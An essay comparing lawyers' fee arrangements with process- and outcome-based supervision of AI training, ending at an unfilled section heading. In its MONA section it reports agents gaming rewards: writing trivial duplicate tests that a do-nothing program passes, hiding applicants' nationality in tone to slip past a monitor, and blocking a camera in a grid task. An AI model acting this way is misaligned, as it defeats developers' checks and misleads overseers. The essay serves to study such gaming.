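# What research on lawyers' fees implies for process-based and outcome-based supervision of AI

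## How lawyers are paid and how AI systems are rewarded

Developers can train an artificial intelligence (AI) system on judgments of the steps it takes, which is called process-based supervision, or on whether its final result succeeds, which is called outcome-based supervision. People who hire lawyers have long faced a similar choice, because they can pay for hours of work, for a finished job or for money won. Economists and legal scholars have spent decades studying how each arrangement changes what lawyers do. Their findings can help AI developers only as far as the ways of paying lawyers match the ways of training AI, and that depends on exactly what each one rewards.

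### Hourly, flat and contingent fees

Under an hourly fee, the client pays for each hour the lawyer reports, whatever the result. The rate covers salaries, overheads and a profit. *Time and Money* (Shepherd and Cloud, 1999) gives the example of a firm that charges $250 an hour for a senior associate, of which $200 covers the firm's costs and $50 is profit. Each extra hour earns the firm another $50 in profit.

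Under a flat fee, the client pays a fixed sum for a case or a defined piece of work. A lawyer who agrees to handle a case for $10,000 receives that amount whether the case takes twenty hours or two hundred, and whether the client wins or loses. A yearly retainer is also fixed, but it covers a year instead of a particular task.

Under a contingent fee, the lawyer is paid only if the client recovers money, and usually takes a share of the recovery, often one third. At that rate, a client who recovers $90,000 pays the lawyer $30,000. Shepherd and Cloud class the contingent fee as a kind of flat fee because neither pays the lawyer directly for extra time. This grouping suits their study of who bears the risk of a long case, but it obscures a difference that matters for incentives, which they acknowledge in a footnote. Extra hours can increase the recovery and therefore the contingent fee, while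 nothing the lawyer does can increase a flat fee once the parties have agreed on it.

Sometimes someone other than the client pays the lawyer. The state pays assigned counsel, who are private lawyers defending people too poor to hire one, and insurers pay lawyers to defend the people they insure. The payer's rules then affect how much work the lawyer does.

Corporate clients pay for most legal work by the hour. According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), 90% of legal spending is billed at standard hourly rates, but the figure comes from a database of spending by corporate legal departments and leaves out most of what private individuals pay. Individuals more often pay flat or contingent fees. Lawyers practising alone commonly charge flat fees for wills, house purchases and family matters. Contingent fees are standard in American personal injury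 cases, though most US jurisdictions forbid them in criminal defence.

Some very expensive lawyers also avoid hourly billing. Choi (2018), in *In Defense of the Billable Hour*, cites Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a New York firm that advises on mergers and typically charges a percentage of the deal's value. Bartlit Beck, a firm of trial lawyers with clients as large as Amazon, refuses to bill by the hour and combines flat and contingent fees. Choi describes a bell-shaped pattern, with hourly billing most common in the middle of the market, where large firms do repeat work for large companies.

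### Why hourly billing spread

According to a Thomson Reuters history, the billable hour dates to 1913 but became standard only in the early 1970s. For most of the time before that, American lawyers charged flat fees, took a share of winnings, or billed at the end for what they thought the work was worth.

Shepherd and Cloud trace the change to a reform of court procedure. In 1938, new federal rules gave each side in a lawsuit broad powers to demand documents and testimony from the other before trial, a process known as discovery. Many states copied the rules over the next two decades. Lawyers could no longer predict how long a case would take, because much of the work now depended on what the opponent did. Under a flat fee, a lawyer received nothing for the extra hours. If a case ran fifty hours over the estimate and the lawyer could have earned $150 an hour elsewhere, the lawyer lost $7,500.

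Large companies could bear the risk of a long lawsuit more easily than law firms could, because a company with hundreds of lawsuits can expect the long and short ones to balance out. Most law firms were too small for that. In the late 1950s, only 38 in the country had more than fifty lawyers. Lawyers who still quoted a flat fee added a margin to cover the risk, and billing manuals of the time suggested about 25%. Many corporate clients concluded that paying by the hour was cheaper, even if some lawyers padded their bills, and they asked for it.

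The legal profession also campaigned for the change. Lawyers' real incomes had fallen since 1938, and in 1958 the American Bar Association sent every member a pamphlet urging them to keep time records. Surveys appeared to show that lawyers who kept them earned about 40% more. Shepherd and Cloud point out that none of this material explained why a client would agree to an arrangement that simply cost more. They attribute most of the later rise in incomes to the growing complexity of law and business.

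Choi instead attributes hourly billing to the legal departments that companies built up in the 1970s. Their staff had worked in law firms and knew how long a job should take, so they wanted itemised hourly bills with figures they could compare and dispute. As evidence against the risk account, he observes that firms and clients have both grown far larger since then, which should have made risk less important and payment by results more common, yet hourly billing persisted. Wachtell also fits the risk account badly, since it is a fairly small firm that takes on risk from some of the largest companies in the world.

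The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Choi allows. Unpredictable cases gave lawyers a reason to abandon the flat fee, and clients who could understand a bill had less to fear from hourly billing. Choi adds that an hourly bill both determines the payment and gives the client a record of the work to inspect.

### The principal-agent problem and the alter ego lawyer

In economics, the principal is the party who wants work done, and the agent is the party who does it and knows more about it. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to serve the principal when their interests differ and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. The problem is hard to solve in law because a client may never learn how good the work was. For instance, a client whose lawyer settles early rarely learns how a trial would have turned out.

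Researchers need a standard of perfect service to measure how far a lawyer departs from the client's interest. Johnson's *Lawyers' Choice* (1980) supplied one, an imaginary "alter ego" lawyer. This lawyer has complete information, wants only to help the client, and does exactly what the client would authorise if the client knew everything the lawyer knows.

The alter ego chooses the number of hours, h, that maximizes B(h) − wh. Here w is what an hour costs the client, and B(h) is the benefit the client can expect after h hours of work, with each possible sum weighted by its probability, so that a 75% chance of $1,000 counts as $750. Early hours on a case usually add more than later ones, so the best stopping point comes where B′(h) = w, when one more hour would add just what it costs. Working until further hours add nothing would produce the largest recovery but leave the client with less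 after paying the bill.

Johnson illustrates the rule with a lawyer who has spent $2,000 of time on a case and receives an offer of $10,000, which would leave the client $8,000. If another $5,000 of work would probably raise the recovery to $25,000, the client would keep $18,000, so the alter ego keeps working, and a lawyer who settles has done too little for the client. If the same work would raise the recovery only to $12,000, the client would keep $5,000, so the alter ego accepts the offer, and a lawyer who refuses it has done too much.

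Johnson assumed that real lawyers also want to earn an income. He predicted that hourly lawyers would tend to work past the alter ego's stopping point, since each further hour brings in money until the client balks, and that contingent fee lawyers would tend to stop before it. A lawyer with a one-third share bears the whole cost of the next hour but receives only a third of what it adds, so a purely self-interested lawyer stops where B′(h) = 3w, when another hour would still add three times its cost. Choi notes that a flat fee gives an even weaker incentive, because extra work earns the lawyer nothing. These are all predictions from theory, as Johnson acknowledged of his own, and he expected professional ethics and pride to weaken the effects.

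Johnson also doubted that anyone could apply the alter ego standard exactly. Even a devoted lawyer would have to estimate the cost of each step, its effect on the chance of winning, the opponent's likely response and the value of every alternative. Clients are less able to check whether a lawyer met the standard, and Johnson wrote that most excess work can look afterwards like an honest misjudgment or bad luck. The standard is still useful because it defines "too much" and "too little" work.

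Researchers have applied this framework to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a developer who specifies a reward for an AI system is like a principal writing a contract for an agent. Contracts almost never cover every situation, and rewards leave similar gaps between what the developer specified and what people value. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the language model as the agent and derives mathematically the reward the principal should offer. In AI, the counterpart of the alter ego would be a system that does exactly what its developer would approve if the developer understood the task as fully as the system does.

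### How a reward trains an AI system

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and a person or a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that behaviour like the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The model receives nothing it could spend or save, which is one reason to doubt the comparison with lawyers.

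An early experiment at the AI company DeepMind is a simple example of the cycle. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on school arithmetic problems. In one version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a program discarded those with a wrong final answer, and the researchers trained the model to imitate solutions that remained. They then repeated the procedure with the improved model.

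Other methods also use the failed attempts. The company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. The algorithm makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

The difference between outcome-based and process-based supervision lies in what earns the score. Suppose a model must carry out a ten-step calculation whose correct answer is 480, and makes three attempts:

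- In the sound attempt, all ten steps are right and the answer is 480.
- In the slip attempt, nine steps are right, but an error in the tenth gives 470.
- In the lucky attempt, the model wrongly adds 20 in step four, wrongly subtracts 20 in step seven, and ends at 480.

A developer using outcome-based supervision scores only the final answer, so the sound and lucky attempts each get 1 and the slip attempt gets 0. Training then makes every step of the lucky attempt more likely, including its two mistakes.

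A developer using process-based supervision grades each step, including the last. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. Under that rule, the sound attempt has ten correct steps, the slip attempt nine and the lucky attempt three. A grader who judged each step on its own would count eight correct steps in the lucky attempt. Either way, the slip attempt ranks above the lucky one, whereas grading by final answer ranks them the other way round.

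Checking steps by hand is slow. Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions and used them to train a second model, called a process reward model, that predicts whether the steps so far are correct. Such a model can score far more attempts than people could read. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), developers also generate step labels automatically or combine automatic labels with human ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that produces a step checker without any step labels. The researchers reward the checker only for predicting correctly whether a solution's final answer is right, and it learns to examine the steps because doing so improves the prediction. "Process-based" therefore describes what the grader judges when scoring an attempt, and the grader may have learned its judgment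 from outcomes.

Developers also mix rewards. For the first version of its reasoning model, DeepSeek added two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between prescribed markers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used no trained reward models, whether outcome-based or process-based, on reasoning tasks because such models had proved vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that, in a later stage, DeepSeek added trained models that scored answers for helpfulness and safety.

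### Four things a payer can reward

A lawyer's fee or an AI system's training reward is based on one of four things: the amount of work, steps that someone judges good, a finished deliverable, or the result. A deliverable is what the agent hands over, such as a drafted contract or a computer program. The result is what the principal wanted the deliverable to achieve.

| What the payer rewards | Lawyers | AI systems |
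|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | Hourly fee, with no review of the bill | A score that rises with the length of an attempt or its number of steps |
| Steps judged good | Nearest counterpart: hourly fee, with the client reviewing the bill item by item | Process-based supervision |
| Finished deliverable | Flat fee | Completion reward: a score for work that meets a stated specification, such as a checklist or a set of tests |
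| Result | Contingent fee | Outcome-based supervision |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield support the general idea that a reward resembles a contract. The row-by-row matching of fees to rewards does not appear in any of the works named above. It is an inference, and a hypothesis to test against evidence. Some of the matches are closer than others.

The hourly fee appears twice because its effect depends on what the client does with the bill. A corporate lawyer told researchers in Johnson's time about a client that received one bill a year, with a single line reading "for services performed during the past year: $985,000". A client can't tell useful hours from wasted ones from such a bill. Today's corporate legal departments, by contrast, scrutinise every line, according to Thomson Reuters. Law firms in its data collect about 90% of what their hours worked are worth at negotiated rates. Part of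 the gap comes from firms cutting hours before they send the bill, often because they expect the client to object.

Grading a model's steps differs in two ways from even a careful review of a lawyer's hourly bill. The grader reads the step itself, or at least the step as the model wrote it down, while the client reads only the lawyer's description of the work. A client who accepts an item also pays for however long it took, so slow work earns more than equally good fast work, whereas a process reward doesn't depend on how long the step took. Longer attempts still earn more if the developer adds up the scores of good steps, but they need not if the developer uses the average or the lowest score.

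Neither the flat fee nor the completion reward grows when the agent does more than the job requires, but they differ in how strictly anyone checks the work. A lawyer normally collects a flat fee even for a weak brief, unless it is bad enough to provoke a dispute. An AI system may get no reward for a program that fails its tests, so a completion reward with demanding tests is closer to payment for results than a flat fee is.

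A contingent fee rises with the sum recovered, whereas the outcome reward for a mathematics problem is usually all or nothing. The deliverable and the result are also hard to tell apart in mathematics, because the correct answer is both. They are easier to tell apart in software, where a program can pass every test its developer wrote and still not do what its users need, much as a well-drafted claim can lose in court.

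If the table is right, AI systems trained on a reward should show the same distortions that researchers find in lawyers paid by the fee in the same row, and systems trained on the other rewards should show them less. For example, padding should be worst where the score rises with the amount of work, and should shrink as the grader gets better at recognising useless steps. If padding were just as common in systems rewarded only for correct answers, that would be evidence against the match between fees and rewards.

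## The case for judging the work

### When a client can check the bill

Choi defends hourly billing as a way for clients to monitor their lawyers. He starts from agency costs, the economists' term for everything a principal loses because the agent has interests of its own. These include what the principal spends on watching and directing the agent, what the agent gives up to prove its loyalty, and whatever harm remains. No fee removes these costs, so the client must look for the one that keeps them lowest.

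Choi's central claim is that monitoring can correct the unnecessary work that hourly fees encourage, but not the missing work that results from flat and contingent fees. A client can dispute an entry on an hourly bill, and a lawyer who falsifies one commits fraud, but work that nobody did leaves no entry to dispute. For example, a company may discover only long after a merger has closed that its lawyers overlooked a problem in the other firm's records. Economists call such a service a "credence good" because the buyer may be unable to judge its quality even after paying. Hourly billing removes one reason for the lawyer to skimp on quality, though it does not make quality easier to judge.

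Monitoring works best when the client is a corporate legal department. Its staff can cap hours in advance and require permission to exceed the cap. They can also send the next case to another firm, which matters a great deal to a firm that depends on repeat business. Monitoring adds little cost, because many firms record hours even on cases they bill in other ways.

The theory therefore predicts hourly billing where the client understands the work and expects to buy more of it. A person who needs a will meets neither condition. A company fighting a hostile takeover may have excellent lawyers on its staff, but they have probably never handled a takeover before, and the company may not need the same outside firm again. Choi expects both clients to prefer another kind of fee, which would explain why hourly billing is most common in the middle of the market.

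He gives a numerical example of what goes wrong when a client who cannot monitor the lawyer pays by the hour. Suppose a lawsuit should bring in $1,500. Half of such lawsuits need $1,000 of legal work and half need $3,000, and only the lawyer can tell which kind a case is. A lawyer paid by the hour will accept either kind, so on average the client pays $2,000 and loses $500. If the client offers a flat $1,000, lawyers accept only the cheap cases, and the client makes $500 on each. An expert client could pick out the cheap cases without help, and so would do equally well under either fee.

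Some of the predictions Choi draws from the theory contradict common advice. The Association of Corporate Counsel recommends flat fees for familiar, routine lawsuits, but Choi thinks hourly billing makes most sense for routine work, because clients can judge that work. He also expects companies to use hourly billing more as their legal departments grow more expert. His evidence is historical and descriptive. It shows which clients pay by the hour, but he does not measure whether the clients who monitor most closely get less padding or better work.

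Choi does not discuss AI, so applying his theory to it is an inference. A developer always has leverage over a system because it controls every reward the system receives. That leaves only the expertise of the overseer, the person or program that judges the steps, in question. By Choi's reasoning, process-based supervision should suit tasks where the overseer can tell a useful step from a useless one.

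### Tasks whose results come too late

Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit, argued for process-based AI in a 2022 essay, *Supervise process, not outcomes*. The essay points out that people already trust much work without having seen results from similar work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can explain how they dated the surrounding sediment.

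Ought's first argument is that if developers rely on outcomes, AI will become good at persuading people and holding their attention sooner than it becomes good at planning for the long term. Training on outcomes requires many results, and some arrive much faster than others. A developer can find out within minutes whether a video held someone's attention, but would have to wait decades to score a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. The results of policy decisions and theoretical research are also slow to arrive.

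The proposed solution is to divide a long task into short steps that a person can demonstrate or judge. For example, someone wondering whether to take iron supplements could:

- pin down the question
- search for studies
- check whether each study is relevant, randomised and reasonably free of bias
- discard the weak ones
- summarise the rest

A supervisor can check every one of those steps without ever learning whether the supplements helped.

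This seems to conflict with Choi's account, in which clients give up on monitoring when the work is unfamiliar. The two positions are compatible only if an unfamiliar task can be divided into familiar steps, and Ought itself called this division the fundamental problem to solve. Such a division may not always be possible. For example, a company's lawyers could check every document in a takeover defence and still not know whether the overall strategy was sound.

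The second argument is that a system judged on its process has less reason to game a measure of its results. Rewards rarely capture everything a developer wants, so corrupting the measure may be easier for a capable enough system than doing the job. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximize users' total satisfaction over many conversations, which could raise its score by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. The researchers' rule of thumb is to reward outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and to judge the process otherwise.

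Ought expected process-based systems to find it hard to beat outcome-based ones. Training a whole system towards one measured goal nearly always improves its score on that goal, and by 2022 this approach had displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Ought suggested that an advanced process-based system might protect itself by rejecting changes that made its parts harder to understand. One reader replied that the people running such a system would still face strong pressure to train it on outcomes. DeepSeek later rewarded its reasoning model for correct answers, which fits that prediction.

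### Rewarding a step by its prospects

Ought offered no experiment showing that judging steps prevents gaming. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a method designed to prevent gaming even when the overseer cannot recognise it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They distinguish between two kinds of reward hacking. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In a multi-step hack, an early action sets up a later one, and neither would be enough alone. MONA is meant to stop only multi-step hacks.

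Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for everything that follows it. If r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on, training favours the first step that leads to the highest expected total:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Developers often give later rewards less weight, but they still count. MONA removes the later rewards and puts a judgment in their place, so that training favours the first step with the highest value of:

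r₁ + A₁

Here A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. The overseer scores how useful the step looks, without observing what it leads to.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely on the basis of that score and any immediate reward.
4. The agent takes the next step, and nothing it earns there changes the credit for the first.

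Suppose an agent must write tests for a program and then write the program, earning up to one point for each step. Thorough tests earn 0.9, but the agent's program passes only 60% of them, for a total of 1.5. Trivial tests are also correct and earn 0.9, and the program passes all of them, for a total of 1.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 0.9, so the agent gains nothing by writing tests that are easier to pass.

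Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained the ordinary way was cheating openly. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The experiment was artificial in one respect, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer. Without that instruction, it solved the problems too well to leave room for improvement.

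In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

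The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, and the monitor detected almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching the nationalities did not affect its performance.

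The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for each box it pushed in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. In a further test, an agent that had always cheated stopped doing so after training with MONA.

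In the two language-model experiments, both training methods used the same scores for each step, so scoring the steps was not enough to prevent cheating. The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated because training also credited their early steps with later rewards. This is a problem for developers who only add step scores to ordinary reinforcement learning, because training can still reinforce an early step that makes it easier to score well on later ones.

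The drawback of MONA is that the agent will not learn good plans that its overseer cannot appreciate. The researchers' example is "Move 37", which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring the move in advance would probably have given it a low score.

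In theory, the loss has a limit. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer scores each step by the result an expert could expect to reach from there, an agent perfectly trained on those scores does at least as well as the expert, and can do better. Even so, they saw MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people could no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could manage by watching for reward hacking and correcting it.

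### Experiments in mathematics

Earlier experiments tested whether judging the steps makes a system better or worse at its task. Researchers began with mathematics, where they could check both the steps and the answers.

Uesato and colleagues compared the outcome-based version of their model on school arithmetic with one trained to imitate complete solutions written by people, which they counted as process-based. Each version wrote 96 solutions to every test problem and gave its most common answer. The two were about equally accurate. The process-based version got 22.3% of the problems wrong, and the outcome-based version got 23.5% wrong.

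The two versions differed more in how they reached the right answers. Among problems answered correctly, human graders found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the process-based version's solutions and 19.8% of the outcome-based version's. One of the outcome-based version's solutions included a step in which a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still arrived at the correct total. The size of the gap is uncertain because the graders often disagreed. If both graders had to object for a solution to count as flawed, the error rate was 4.8% for the process-based version and 7.9% for the outcome-based version. If one objection was enough, the rates were 18.0% and 31.7%.

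Good reasoning did not always require people to judge the steps. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the actual correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. Using this model to provide rewards cut the outcome-based version's rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured result.

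*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more judgments. The OpenAI team had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The labellers knew the correct final answers and marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first bad one. The researchers mainly chose solutions that reached the wrong answer but that their best step-scoring model so far had rated highly, because labels on these were the most useful for training it.

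They then used the trained step-scorer to choose the best of 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* reports that the scorer's choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two scoring models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison using identical solutions, and judging steps again did better. They think this is because a step label shows where a mistake is, while a wrong final answer shows only that there is one.

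Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. The claim goes a little further than the experiment, which never used either scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions. The experiment showed that a step-scorer is good at choosing among finished attempts, but not how a model would behave after being trained to get high scores from one. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also cautioned that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

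Palandye, Glick and Kaul (July 2026) did train models on step rewards in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They used a very small language model, with about half a billion parameters, and the same school arithmetic problems as Uesato and colleagues. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and the quality of the reasoning on 45.

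| Training reward | Correct answers | Solutions with valid reasoning | Average difference in length from the reference, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.64 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.49 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.49 |

The process reward produced the most correct answers but the worst reasoning. Palandye and colleagues say in their abstract that the process-only model's reasoning was more valid and closer to the reference length than the outcome-only model's, but their figures show the opposite. The process-only model often repeated steps or contradicted itself, which looks like padding despite the length penalty. Adding a small outcome reward largely corrected this. However, a mixture with only 10% process reward produced 49.3% correct answers, fewer than the outcome reward alone.

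These results call for caution. The researchers trained each version only once, so they cannot say how much of the difference was due to chance. The process reward also required a worked solution to compare against, which would not exist for the forecasting and policy tasks that Ought had in mind.

### Steps that look good but do not work

An overseer may approve a step that looks sensible but achieves nothing or does harm. The step-scorer that Lightman and colleagues trained made mistakes of this kind. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The scorer accepted a step in which the model counted only five ways for this to happen, one for each colour. After Alice's move, Bob has two balls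 of the colour he received and could return either, so there are ten ways out of thirty, and the probability is 1/3 instead of 1/6.

An error like this matters more in training than in choosing among finished solutions, because training makes the approved mistake more common. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a trained step-scorer is as open to gaming as a trained scorer of final answers. The written steps also may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

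Checking the overseer's approvals against later results can catch mistakes about individual steps, but it can also bring the cheating back, because an overseer who relies on results rewards whatever produces a good score. Developers already do something similar for agents that act in the world, where it is often unclear whether a single action was correct until its consequences appear. Farquhar and colleagues found that the cheating returned in a variant of the loan experiment. They gave each rewritten application to a separate model that was no longer being trained, and scored it by whether that model made the rewarded decision. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because doing so led the separate model to the rewarded answer.

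Farquhar and colleagues recommend a middle course for most purposes, in which the overseer predicts how useful a step will be but does not observe what follows. They also advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Their grid experiment suggests that the predictions need not be very accurate. When they added large random errors to the predictions, the agent could still do the task well without cheating under some settings, although it had to learn from rewards somewhat further ahead. Random errors are easier to tolerate than a consistent blind spot, which an agent can learn to exploit. They also acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead its overseer about the step it is taking.

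The objection therefore narrows the case for judging the work but does not defeat it. A client who approves pointless research wastes money, but can still be better off than one who pays for a result the lawyer has faked. Judging the work makes most sense when the overseer understands the steps and the available measure of success is late, incomplete or easy to manipulate. Measures of success in long-range forecasting and policy clearly have such problems, but it is much less certain that anyone understands the steps well enough to judge the work.

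## The case for paying by results

A principal who cannot judge the work can often still judge the result. Someone injured in a car crash may not know whether the lawyer should have hired a second medical expert, but can see how much money the case brought in. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, made this argument for contingent fees in a 1986 decision. *Competition and Contingency Fees* (Engstrom and Holland-Stergar, 2026) quotes his view that such fees use "private incentives rather than careful monitoring" to align the lawyer's interests with the client's. Easterbrook accepted that the alignment was imperfect, since a lawyer with a one-third share may still settle too early, but preferred it to the conflict of interests that hourly fees can create.

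### Credit and insurance for the client

Engstrom and Holland-Stergar cite an estimate that contingent fees finance about 96% of American personal injury cases. They describe the fee as payment for three services: legal work, credit and insurance. The lawyer provides credit by paying expenses, which can reach five or six figures, as they arise. The lawyer provides insurance by receiving no fee if the case fails and usually absorbing the expenses as well.

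To see what the insurance is worth, suppose a client has a 70% chance of recovering $90,000, and the case needs $20,000 of legal work. The client would end up with these amounts:

| Fee | Case won | Case lost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | $70,000 | −$20,000 | $43,000 |
| One-third contingent | $60,000 | $0 | $42,000 |

The contingent fee costs the client $1,000 on average and removes a 30% chance of losing $20,000, which could ruin someone who is already out of work. The lawyer can bear that risk more easily. A firm with a hundred such cases, each independent of the others, would almost always win between 60 and 80 of them, so its fees would total between $1.8 million and $2.4 million for $2 million of work. Shepherd and Cloud used the same reasoning to explain why large corporate clients, with hundreds of lawsuits of their own, accepted hourly billing. In Germany, where contingent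 fees have been rare, people buy litigation insurance instead.

The fee also gives lawyers a reason to turn away weak cases, and it spares clients from supervising work they do not understand. Only the advantage of less supervision clearly carries over to AI. The arguments from insurance and credit have no counterpart in training, because a model has no savings to risk and pays no expenses on the developer's behalf. This comparison is an inference from how training works, since the legal literature discusses only people.

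### Class actions, where no client is watching

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many others with the same complaint. Most members of the class take no part and may each have only a few dollars at stake, so nobody has much reason to supervise the lawyers. The defendant also has little reason to object to the lawyers' fee if it comes out of a settlement the defendant has already agreed to pay. That leaves the judge, who must approve the fee, to scrutinize it.

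Fitzpatrick (2021), in *A Fiduciary Judge's Guide to Awarding Fees in Class Actions*, argues that judges should choose the fee that rational class members would choose for themselves. To work out what that would be, he draws on economic models and on the fees that sophisticated clients agree with their lawyers. He concludes that the evidence casts doubt on three common practices:

- presuming that the lawyers should get only 25% of the recovery
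- lowering the percentage when the recovery exceeds $100 million
- lowering it again when the fee exceeds the lodestar, which is reasonable hours times a reasonable rate, by more than some multiple

The second practice can weaken incentives. Suppose a judge awards 25% of recoveries up to $100 million and 15% of the whole of any larger recovery. Lawyers who settle for $99 million earn $24.75 million, while lawyers who hold out for $120 million earn only $18 million. The judge could avoid this by applying the lower rate only to the part above $100 million. The lawyers would then earn $28 million from the larger settlement, but they would keep just 15 cents of each dollar above $100 million, so a purely self-interested lawyer would stop working when another hour would still add nearly seven times its cost to the recovery.

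The third practice can turn a percentage fee back into an hourly one. If the lawyers have worked 10,000 hours at $500 an hour, the lodestar is $5 million, and a cap of four times the lodestar limits the fee to $20 million. At 25%, they reach the cap with a recovery of $80 million. Above that amount, a larger recovery adds nothing to their fee unless they also report more hours, each of which raises the cap by $2,000.

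In an earlier study of class settlements, Fitzpatrick found that the lawyers' percentage fell sharply as settlements grew. Judges may have good reasons to lower the percentage, because a settlement ten times as large does not necessarily take ten times the work, and class members would not want to pay more than they need to. He acknowledges that more data on sophisticated clients would help settle the matter.

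Prestipino and Klausner (2025) collected every fee awarded over ten years in class actions and similar shareholder suits by the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many such cases. They judged the average and median fees to be well within a reasonable range. Critics who think the court's fees are already too high for the hours worked cite extreme outliers, which made up 1% of the cases that settled or went to trial. This is evidence against routine overpayment, but data on the size of fees cannot show whether they made the lawyers work harder.

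The timing of the judge's fee decision also affects lawyers' incentives. Lawyers who learn their share only after the settlement must decide how much to invest in a case without knowing what a larger recovery would earn them. *Is the Price Right*, a study of securities class actions, therefore proposes that courts set the fee at the start.

### A price that competition does not set

Engstrom and Holland-Stergar object that lawyers do not compete on the price of a contingent fee. The usual share is about a third, as it was in the late 1950s, even though the risk of losing and the size of awards have changed. Lawyers charge much the same for a routine car crash as for a difficult medical malpractice case. In 2024, the researchers searched the websites of 500 injury firms. Only 22 stated a percentage, and just one advertised that it charged less than its competitors.

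Their strongest evidence comes from Kentucky, where courts simplified procedures around 1980. The average length of a case fell from sixteen months to five, with no apparent effect on results, and lawyers spent less time on each case. Clients who paid by the hour saved about 24%, but those who paid a contingent fee saved nothing, because their lawyers charged the same percentage for less work.

This objection concerns how lawyers and clients divide the money, and most of the incentive argument still holds. A lawyer with a one-third share gains from a larger recovery whether competition or custom sets the share. Lower fees could even weaken the incentive. By Johnson's reasoning, a self-interested lawyer with a one-third share stops working when another hour would add only three times its cost to the recovery. Cutting the share to a quarter would raise that threshold to four times. Engstrom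 and Holland-Stergar themselves oppose legal caps on contingent fees, partly because they expect caps to worsen the conflict between lawyer and client. They also stress that existing fees are not necessarily too high.

The objection is stronger against the claim that clients need not judge legal work. A client who pays by results does not have to supervise the lawyer but still has to choose one, and better lawyers win noticeably more. If good and bad lawyers all charge a third of the recovery, clients cannot use price to tell them apart. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar propose giving clients better information, drawn from closing statements that lawyers would prepare at the end of each case.

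### Training on answers a program can check

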